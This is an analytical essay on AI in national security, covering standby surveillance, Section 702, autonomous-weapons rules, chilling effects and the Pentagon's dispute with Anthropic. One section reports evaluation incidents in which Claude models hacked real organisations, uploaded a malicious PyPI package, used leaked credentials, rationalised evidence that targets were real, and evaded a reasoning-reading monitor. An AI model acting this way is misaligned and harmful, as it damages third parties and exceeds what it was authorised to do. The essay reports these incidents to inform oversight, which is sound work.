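That proposal has two weaknesses. First, a system that has never watched a whole population is unlikely to be 99.991% reliable on its first day, and the obvious way to make it reliable is to use it, in which case it would no longer be on standby. Second, the system would have to cover the world. Bostrom says it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without it if a single attacker could kill billions. A country of 70 million people contains fewer than 1% of the world's potential attackers, so its own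 system would leave it exposed to nearly all of them. The argument therefore supports a global system, which nobody is close to building, much more strongly than it supports one government keeping a surveillance system in reserve.

Bostrom discusses the dangers himself, as a reader pointed out in reply to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that criticises his remedy. He says that a surveillance system could protect despots from rebellion, and that building one for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk "even if one does not intend for the key to be turned". He also quotes Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the state switched on only with a warrant. Even if the state respected the law for years, the cameras would be hard to remove, and someone could later misuse them. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun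 in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall.

His main safeguard is "structured transparency", in which the system runs only if several independent parties agree. Suppose there are five, each with a 10% chance of approving an abusive order. If all five must agree, one abusive order in 100,000 gets through. But if each has a 95% chance of answering and approving in a real emergency, the system runs in only 77% of emergencies. If any three are enough, it runs in 99.9% of emergencies, but just under 1% of abusive orders get through. These figures assume that the five decide independently. If one president appoints all of them and they vote as a bloc, the chance that an abusive order gets through rises to 10%.

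### The turnkey argument

The opposing argument is named after a remark that former NSA official William Binney made to Bamford in 2012. He held his thumb and forefinger close together and said, "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian state."

Edward Snowden made the argument famous a year later. Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras (2013), in *Edward Snowden*, identified him as the source of the biggest leak in the NSA's history. In the filmed interview accompanying their article, Snowden said that only policy restrained the surveillance state. He predicted a "turnkey tyranny" in which a new leader would "find the switch" and cite some crisis as a reason for more power, and people would be unable to oppose it.

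A surveillance system held in reserve can be misused later even if everyone in office today means well. In a second part of the interview, which Common Dreams (2013) reported that July, Snowden said that America had good people with good values, but that its power structures were "working to their own ends to extend their capabilities". On this view, a system stays idle because the people in charge intend it to, and an election, a resignation or a crisis can change who they are or what they intend. A leader who had to build the system first would need to ask for money, hire staff and sign contracts, and people could notice and object at each step.

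Policy on AI in national security can change quickly. In June 2026, one sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cancelled the previous administration's memorandum on the subject and its accompanying guidance. The new memorandum has its own protections, including a ban on using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". But the next president could replace it just as quickly, and under its own terms it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It also requires that no company be able to block or disable an AI system on which national security staff depend. This protects the staff if a vendor changes its mind, but it also means a vendor can't be one of Bostrom's independent parties.

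Constitutions and statutes limit searches, and a president can't cancel them by signing an order, so Snowden's claim that only policy restrains the state was too strong. But these limits work more slowly than an order does, and courts can't easily stop a programme that has been kept secret from them.

Another objection is that the argument would also count against armies. An army is already built, mostly idle and dangerous in the wrong hands, yet almost every democracy keeps one. Defenders of the argument can answer that an army consists of thousands of people who might refuse an illegal order, whereas software that searches messages needs far fewer people to run it.

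Refusing to build may also gain little time. If a government could assemble the system from commercial parts in six months, a ban on building it would delay a would-be tyrant by only six months. That could still be enough time for a court case or an election.

The United States still holds contested elections more than 14 years after Binney's warning, but this is weaker evidence against the warning than it looks. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone takes office who would use the surveillance system to impose authoritarian rule. The chance that this doesn't happen in 14 years is 0.99¹⁴, or 87%, so Binney's supporters should also expect elections to have continued. Over 30 years, the chance that it happens at least once is 26%.

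Bostrom and Binney agree that an order could turn on such a system quickly, which Bostrom sees as the benefit and Binney as the danger. Choosing between their views depends on how likely and how bad each outcome is, which nobody has measured. If the system had a 0.1% chance each year of preventing a catastrophe and a 1% chance of enabling a tyranny, it would be worth having only if the catastrophe were more than ten times as bad as the tyranny. Bostrom could accept that ratio because he has in mind the deaths of billions, but an official who wants the system to catch ordinary criminals could not.

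### Defence that must recognise an attack

A person must decide to activate surveillance that is held in reserve. But a missile warning system or an automated cyber defence may leave only minutes or seconds to respond, so misreading an alarm becomes as serious a concern as bad intentions.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet missile launch. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers had checked the satellite and radar data directly, which showed no missiles.

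Standby systems are especially prone to confusion between drills and real attacks, because their operators spend most of their time on exercises. Suppose a cyber defence runs 200 drills a year and faces a real attack once in ten years. An operator or a model that treated every activation as a drill would be right about 99.95% of the time but would miss the real attack. The state could label every drill, but the defence would then rely on the label, which an enemy might forge or a technician might get wrong.

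In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The wrong description played a part in the incidents, and the models treated real targets as part of an exercise. This was the reverse of the NORAD error, in which computers presented an exercise as an attack.

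In July the company had published a first account of three of these incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The September report withdrew that explanation. It found that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

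In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic reran the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual pieces of the same evidence without the rest of the episode. The model could therefore interpret the evidence, but did so less well while trying to complete a task.

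Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it kept attacking.

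Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The models had been instructed to hack something, ran without the safeguards that ship with its products, and never tried to hide their actions. But a military cyber unit would give a model similar instructions, and might well ask for a version without those safeguards. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. AI models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in trials is weaker evidence of how they will act in a real crisis.

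The report also shows how a second check can fail. A monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

To illustrate the value of an independent check, suppose a cyber defence detects 99% of real attacks, which come once in ten years, and gives one false alarm a year.

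| Second check | False alarms left per decade | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9% |
| Separate sensor that wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms | 0.1 | 91% |
| Same model again, which wrongly confirms 60% of them | 6 | 14% |

The table's figures are for second checks that also recognise 99% of real attacks. NORAD's officers had something like the separate sensor, because the training data had not affected the radars.

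A state can also choose its response according to how likely an alarm is to be real. When only 9% of alarms are real, false ones outnumber real ones by about ten to one. A response then makes sense only if it prevents more than ten times as much harm in a real attack as it causes in a false alarm. Disconnecting a ministry for an hour might cost £1 million and prevent £50 million of damage, so the system could do that automatically. Striking back at a foreign power grid might prevent another £50 million of damage, but a mistaken strike could cost £1 billion or start a war.

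### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version is 24 pages, up from 15, and adds a flowchart and a working group to help officials, but Breaking Defense reported that it placed no major new limits on developing such weapons.

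The Pentagon directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who decides when and where to activate a weapon, and then lets it choose its targets, could meet that standard. This wording is looser than the description given by a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, who said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop".

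The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they don't select people as targets. These are standby defences, and they would be of little use if they had to wait for approval. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, including automated cyber defences.

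The June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. No updated version seems to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to the rules.

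An update could settle what the rules cover. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions need updating but not replacing. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That would matter for a platform like Maven, where a person orders each attack after software has found the target and compared the weapons.

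Congress has also added some checks. The directive lets the Pentagon waive senior review when a military need is urgent, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notification of these waivers. The section also covers legal reviews when the Pentagon approves and deploys lethal autonomous weapons. A Senate panel has since approved further rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's vote alone does not enact them.

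The Pentagon is meanwhile expanding the forces that such rules would govern. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. According to a memo of 30 November obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026), the command should be ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

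## Civil liberties: when all collected data can be read

States have long collected far more data than their staff can read. A police force may hold months of camera footage and an intelligence agency may store billions of messages, but officers mostly look at people they already suspect. Their limited time has protected everyone else's privacy, even where the law protects it poorly. A general-purpose AI model can review much of the data that officers have no time for, which weakens this protection even if the state collects nothing new.

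### What it costs to read everything

Suppose that each of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States produces 3,750 words a day in messages, emails, posts and transcribed calls, and that a government could collect all of them. The total would be 975 billion words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 8 million full-time readers with no days off, more than three times the federal government's civilian workforce.

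Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 5,000 tokens make up 3,750 English words, so the country's adults would produce about 475 trillion tokens a year. At 10 cents per million tokens, processing them all would cost about $47 million.

Ten cents was a realistic price in 2025, when Google charged that much for text fed into its small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model and OpenAI charged 5 cents for GPT-5 nano. Small models make more mistakes, but at the $5 that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models of that year, the bill would be about $2.4 billion. An agency could also have the cheap model read everything and pass the most interesting 1% to the expensive one, for about $71 million in total. The United States spends more than $70 billion a year on its national intelligence programme, so it could afford any of these options.

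Computing capacity wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. Google said in October 2025 that its products were processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, and this job would need about 3% of that. The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting, storing and transcribing the words, which could easily exceed the cost of reading them. No government is known to hold so much text on every adult, but a government that holds part of it no longer has to choose whose messages to read.

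### What counts as mass surveillance

Mass surveillance can be defined as collecting or analysing personal information about a large part of a population without a reason to suspect each person. Governments and their critics disagree about nearly every part of that definition. The definition mattered in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the company's limit wasn't needed because law and policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans.

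Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by a writer at the Brennan Center, replies that this reassurance depends on what the Pentagon leaves out, namely records the government buys from companies and Americans' messages it picks up while spying on foreigners. The table compares three possible tests.

| Activity | Did the state force companies to hand over Americans' records in bulk? | Did it acquire them in bulk by any means? | Did it analyse them in bulk? |
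|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's phone-records programme, exposed in 2013 | Yes | Yes | Partly, since analysts started from chosen numbers |
| Buying location records from millions of phones | No | Yes | Only if someone searches them all |
| Keeping Americans' messages to foreign targets | Yes, though the targets are foreign | Yes | Only if someone reads them all |
| Profiling everyone from public posts | No | Only if the state copies them | Yes |

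A test based on analysis fits AI best, because a model changes what a state can learn from data it already has. But that test is too broad on its own. A tax office that checks every return for signs of fraud also analyses a whole population without suspecting anyone in particular, and few people object. The test also has to consider what the state is looking for and what it may do with the answer.

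Some AI companies define mass surveillance more broadly than the Pentagon does. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, writes in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory) that his company's understanding with the Pentagon also rules out mass surveillance through purchased data.

### Buying data that would otherwise need a warrant

The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government needed a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In June 2026 it extended this reasoning to much shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Federal agencies argue that these rulings apply only when the government compels a company to produce records. They can buy similar records from data brokers, companies that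 collect and resell personal information, without asking a judge.

The Pentagon has admitted that it buys such data but has not said how much. Just Security has compiled findings by journalists and members of Congress. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The Defense Intelligence Agency received location data from smartphones, including some in the United States. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day, some of which include people's browsing history or the contents of their communications.

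An agency can defend these purchases by pointing out that advertisers and foreign governments can buy the same records, so a ban would leave the American government knowing less than an advertiser. But an advertiser can't arrest people or put them on a watchlist. The protection in *Carpenter* also means little if an agency can avoid it by buying the records.

Purchased records often lack names, which used to give people some protection. Older software, such as a Palantir tool used by the immigration agency ICE, linked records mainly through shared details like a phone number. Language models can work from what people write and how they write it. In studies that Just Security cites, AI agents matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some interviewees even though researchers had removed identifying details from the interviews. Others inferred people's politics from text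 that didn't mention politics. An analyst could therefore search the data by trait instead of by name, for example to find people likely to join a protest against ICE.

The rules leave agencies a lot of discretion. A 2024 framework for commercial data calls for extra protection when a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information, but each agency decides what is substantial. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred agencies from buying some data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never took it up, and similar bills are still pending.

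The American military has misused such discretion before. During the Vietnam War the Army used some 1,500 agents to spy on civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent. With a model to process purchased data, the military could keep files on everyone without sending agents to meetings.

### Section 702 and messages to foreign targets

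Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies make phone, email and cloud companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general rules once a year, but judges don't approve individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the site anoni.net. When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect both sides of the exchange. They call this incidental collection, and the government has never published an estimate of how many Americans it affects.

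The FBI can then search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022, more than 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, after new rules came in. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025. Improper searches have affected people on both sides of American politics. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) recounts that the FBI has admitted to improperly searching for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and people arrested in the racial justice protests of 2020.

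Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court approvals already in force remain valid after the law expires. The court reportedly gave a one-year approval in March, which runs until 17 March 2027. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court's ruling was still secret in late November and that EPIC had sued for its release. Congress is debating whether to restore the power while the public cannot read the latest judgment on how agencies have used it.

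If the approval expires and Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. With 349,823 targets, they would have to file about 1,400 applications every working day, so most of the collection would stop. Two Republican senators have asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

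Supporters hoped to renew Section 702 by attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress sits in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said "a very different 702" would pass if they waited (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). By early December nobody had settled whether the defence bill would include it. Opponents want officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for information about Americans.

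Trust in the people holding the power matters a good deal in this debate. Although the law's wording had not changed, Democratic support for it collapsed for a time in the spring when President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

A rule requiring warrants for searches might also not cover some of what AI can do. An analyst who asks a model to summarise everything a foreign target wrote last year will learn what the target's American friends said, without typing any of their names. People could already do this by reading the messages, but few had time to do it for hundreds of thousands of targets. The number of searches for Americans could fall while officials learned more about them.

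### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine classified records of surveillance programmes like Section 702 and tell the public what it finds. In 2014 it reported that it found no case in which the NSA's phone-records programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. It judged the Section 702 programme much more valuable.

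The board should have five members from both parties and needs three for a quorum. It has had one, the Republican Beth Williams, since early 2025, when Trump removed its Democrats. Without a quorum it can't open new projects, according to the news site The Record, though its staff can continue approved ones. A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the firings were unlawful. The D.C. Circuit appeals court (2025) let the firings stand while the case continued, then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a related dispute over firings at the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court has since ruled, but the board's case was apparently still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to protect the board.

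In April 2026 the board's staff published a report that praised Section 702 and warned that failing to search for Americans when appropriate could leave threats undiscovered. An ACLU lawyer told Nextgov that the report was "the product of a single member" and shouldn't be taken seriously. The report's finding may be right. But in 2023, when the board had more members, its majority also found the programme valuable and still recommended court approval for searches for Americans. Williams dissented, so readers could compare both views of the same secret evidence.

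The remaining staff can still criticise the agencies. PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a later report that found the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity. But the board no longer has a member whose role is to disagree with Williams.

### Europe's exemption

The European Union's AI Act bans or restricts several kinds of AI surveillance, including most live facial recognition by police in public places. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor runs them. This exemption exists because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

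The word "exclusively" is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. If a spy agency and a police force use the same model to search the same footage, the Act covers the police search but may not cover the agency's. Someone in the footage would have no way to tell which of the two had searched it.

Other European law still applies. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in a case against the United Kingdom, that states may intercept communications in bulk if an independent body authorises the interception and safeguards apply at every stage. By contrast, American critics of Section 702 mainly want a control on searches.

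### A thousand threats among 330 million people

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 330 million are planning attacks. A detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 990 of the planners but also flags about 330,000 innocent people, so only about 0.3% of those flagged are real threats. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When what a test looks for is very rare, even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

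No such detector exists, and a real one would probably be much less accurate. There have been too few attackers to train it well, and attackers change how they talk once they know what it flags. It would also run more than once. If the hypothetical detector scanned everyone monthly and its mistakes were independent each time, it would wrongly flag almost 4 million people at least once in a year.

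Security services used to have no good way to investigate this many people. If an investigator spent a 40-hour week on each of the 331,000 people flagged, the work would occupy more than 7,000 investigators for a year. A general-purpose AI model could do a first investigation of each person by reading their messages and the records of their purchases and movements. At $5 per million tokens, reading a million tokens about each person would cost about $1.7 million in total.

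| | Planners still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 990 | 330,000 | 0.3% |
| A model investigates, keeps 95% of planners and clears 99% of the innocent | 941 | 3,300 | 22% |
| A model investigates, keeps 95% of planners and clears half of the innocent | 941 | 165,000 | 0.6% |

If the model clears 99% of the innocent people flagged by the detector, the list becomes short enough for people to check, and more than one in five people on it are real threats. This weakens the old argument that mass surveillance can't work because of false alarms. But the result depends on the model finding new evidence. A model similar to the detector may repeat its mistake if it only rereads the joke that the detector misunderstood.

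To achieve this improvement, the state has examined the private lives of 330,000 innocent people. If the model looks at 50 contacts of each, it may also read messages from as many as 16 million others, most of whom will never find out. The 3,300 who remain on the list may face a police visit, extra searches at the border or a refused visa, and may never learn why.

The people who review the shorter list have reasons to believe it. Just Security points out that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. The article also cites a study in which five language models overestimated by 20% to 60% the chance that their answers were right.

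The base-rate problem does not protect people whose behaviour is common, so mass surveillance is much better at finding ordinary dissenters than at finding terrorists. Suppose a government wants to find everyone who has joined a lawful protest, and 5% of 260 million adults have. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce a list of about 14 million names, 83% of them correct. This detector is much less accurate than the one for attackers, but its list is far more reliable because protesters are far more common.

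### What people stop doing when someone may be watching

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech, reading or association because they fear the consequences of being observed. It is hard to measure because searches that people decide against leave no record. Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 gave researchers a natural experiment, because millions of people learned about surveillance that was already happening.

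The legal scholar Jon Penney counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from early 2012 to August 2014. In a study published in 2016, he found that traffic dropped by between 20% and 30%, depending on the measure, after the Snowden leaks of June 2013, and that the trend changed from rising to falling. Part of the drop may have come from fading interest in the Boston Marathon bombing, which had drawn readers to such subjects two months before the leaks.

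Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google search data from the United States and 40 of its trading partners. They had people rate how likely each search term was to get someone into trouble with the government. Searches for the riskiest terms fell after the leaks, but only by a few percent. Their study covers more countries and a wider range of terms than Penney's, so the smaller effect is probably closer to how most people responded.

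In an experiment, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of 255 participants that the NSA monitors online activity, then showed all of them a made-up Facebook post about American air strikes on Islamic State. Among those who got the reminder, people who thought their opinion was unpopular were less willing to express it, except for those who firmly opposed such monitoring. The participants only reported what they would do, and a reminder in a survey may affect people more than a vague awareness of monitoring does in everyday life.

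Long exposure to surveillance may do more lasting damage. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) compared neighbouring East German counties that had different numbers of secret police informants because they lay in different administrative districts. People in the counties that had more informants trusted each other and the state less, even decades after reunification, and they earned less.

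All these studies concern surveillance by people or older software. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Penney argue in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026) that AI will make the effect much stronger. They say a system could notice any minor offence, link it to a person's official record and respond at once. They describe Lao Duan, a Chinese man blacklisted for unpaid loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognised him at a junction, and a large screen displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

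Schneier and Penney worry mainly about how morality changes. Same-sex relationships and recreational cannabis were once both illegal and widely thought immoral. Many people then came to accept them while they were still illegal, and the law later changed in many places. During the middle stage, some people had to break the law and let others see that no harm came of it. Schneier and Penney argue that this stage could not have happened under perfect enforcement.

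Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Someone who breaks such a law twice a week, with a one in 1,000 chance of being caught each time, has about a 10% chance of being caught in a year. If cameras and software raise the chance to one in ten each time, being caught within the year is practically certain, and few people would take part in a counterculture at that risk.

But Schneier and Penney go too far in saying that social progress becomes impossible. People can argue for changing a law without breaking it, and can point to a neighbouring country that has already changed its own. American gay rights groups also grew during decades of police and FBI surveillance. That history supports a weaker claim, that surveillance makes such change slower and much harder on the first people who try it. The measured effects on reading and searching are consistent with this, though nobody has yet tested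 them in a country where people know that a machine reads everything.

### The case for watching more

American police solved about 58% of murders and 14% of property crimes in 2023, according to the FBI. Victims of crime have rights too, and a model that could search a city's footage for a stolen car or a missing child would help them at little cost. A 2019 review of 40 years of research on security cameras, led by Eric Piza, found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras relative to similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and the review found no significant effect on violent crime.

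That evidence supports cameras in particular places more than a system that follows everyone. A detective investigating a crime can ask a judge for footage from one street on one night, and a model can search it in minutes. The speed comes from the model, so the police would keep most of the benefit if the law let them use the model only to investigate a specific crime.

Officials make a stronger case for foreign intelligence. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily briefing relies on information collected under Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026). The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the country's top general, who warned that losing the power would put American forces at greater risk. These are good reasons to keep collecting foreigners' messages, but weaker reasons to let the FBI search those messages for information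 about Americans without a warrant. The 60% figure covers the whole programme, and a court could approve 7,413 searches a year, or about 30 each working day.

A warrant would not protect the people the programme targets. As *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes, a German or Japanese person who uses an American email service would have no more protection than before. Their own governments could protect them only by negotiating with the US government or by encouraging services that American law doesn't reach.

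Another defence of machine reading is that fewer people could end up seeing private data. An officer searching messages for a threat also reads love letters and medical news. A model could read the same messages, report only those that match a court's order and keep no record of the rest. Many people already let software scan their email for spam without feeling spied on.

The comparison with a spam filter works only as long as the software's instructions stay the same. A spam filter can't report its user to the police, but whoever controls a government's model can quickly switch it from looking for bombs to looking for critics. People can't check what it is looking for, so they may censor themselves even if no human reads their messages. With fewer human readers, fewer people would be in a position to notice and report abuse.

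Barak is more hopeful, because AI can monitor officials as well as citizens. He argues that a safeguard against mass surveillance doesn't have to be perfect, since the abuse involves so many searches. If a monitor detected only one improper search in a thousand, an official who ordered ten million would set off about 10,000 alerts. But an official who looked up a single rival would almost certainly go undetected, and even mass surveillance would stay hidden if the alerts went only to the official who ordered it.

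## Democratic oversight: who decides what the system may do

Oversight of a government's AI systems needs someone outside the chain of command who can find out how the systems are being used, judge whether a use is acceptable, and stop it if it isn't. Alerts about improper searches, for example, have to reach someone who doesn't answer to the official who ordered the searches.

### Learning, judging and stopping

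An overseer needs to be able to learn of an abuse, recognise it as one and stop it, and achieves little without all three abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a parliamentary committee has a 10% chance of learning of an abuse, an 80% chance of recognising it and an 80% chance of stopping it. The committee would stop about 6% of abuses. If it recognised and stopped every abuse it learned of, that share would rise only to 10%, whereas raising its chance of learning of an abuse to 50% would let it stop 32%.

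The table applies the test to the United States.

| Who | Can they learn of a use? | Can they judge it? | Can they stop it? | Outside the chain of command? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Rarely, once the model runs on government computers | Only against its own contract | By a technical block if it still hosts the model, otherwise by not renewing | Yes |
| President and defense secretary | Yes | Yes | Yes, at once | No |
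| Congress | If officials report it | Yes | By passing a law or withholding money, usually over months | Yes |
| Courts | If someone sues | Yes | Yes, by order | Yes |
| Career staff | Often, since they run the system | Yes, informally | By refusing, delaying or reporting it | No |

The president and the defense secretary have all three abilities, but they are also the officials who most need oversight. Inspectors general, who investigate departments from within and report to Congress, are a partial exception. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

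Courts can halt a programme, but only if somebody brings a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations could not challenge Section 702, because they couldn't prove that the government would intercept their messages. The programme's secrecy made that almost impossible to prove.

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

Until 2026 a vendor, Anthropic, supplied some of this oversight, at least on paper, through terms that limited how its models could be used. The limits were looser for Claude Gov, the version for national security work, than for the public version. By January 2026 the military could use Claude Gov to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

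Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". This standard, usually called "any lawful use", lets the government use a model for everything the law permits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the standard in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

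Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a threat to national security, or might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits.

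Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out its justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

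One reason given in Michael's memo is that an Anthropic executive had apparently questioned the use of Claude in a military operation when talking to a software contractor. The memo treats this as evidence of hostility, although the record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the operation's morality or only about Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. This matters for oversight in general because a vendor that learns from this case will ask fewer questions about what soldiers do with its product.

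### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, which sent Anthropic's challenges to different courts. The company filed both on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A 2011 law on military procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's actions on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
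| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, two to one, 25 September |
| What it covers | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors, the designation under the 2011 law | The designation under the 2018 law |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2011 law didn't apply. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. An article on the legal site Lawfare points out that Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service had got malware into classified networks, and that the government doesn't need such powers to stop using a vendor. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers.

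The law also requires the defense secretary to conclude that no less intrusive measure would work, and to notify committees of Congress. Hegseth wrote to the committees, but his letters didn't describe any less intrusive measures he had considered, so they gave Congress little help in judging his decision.

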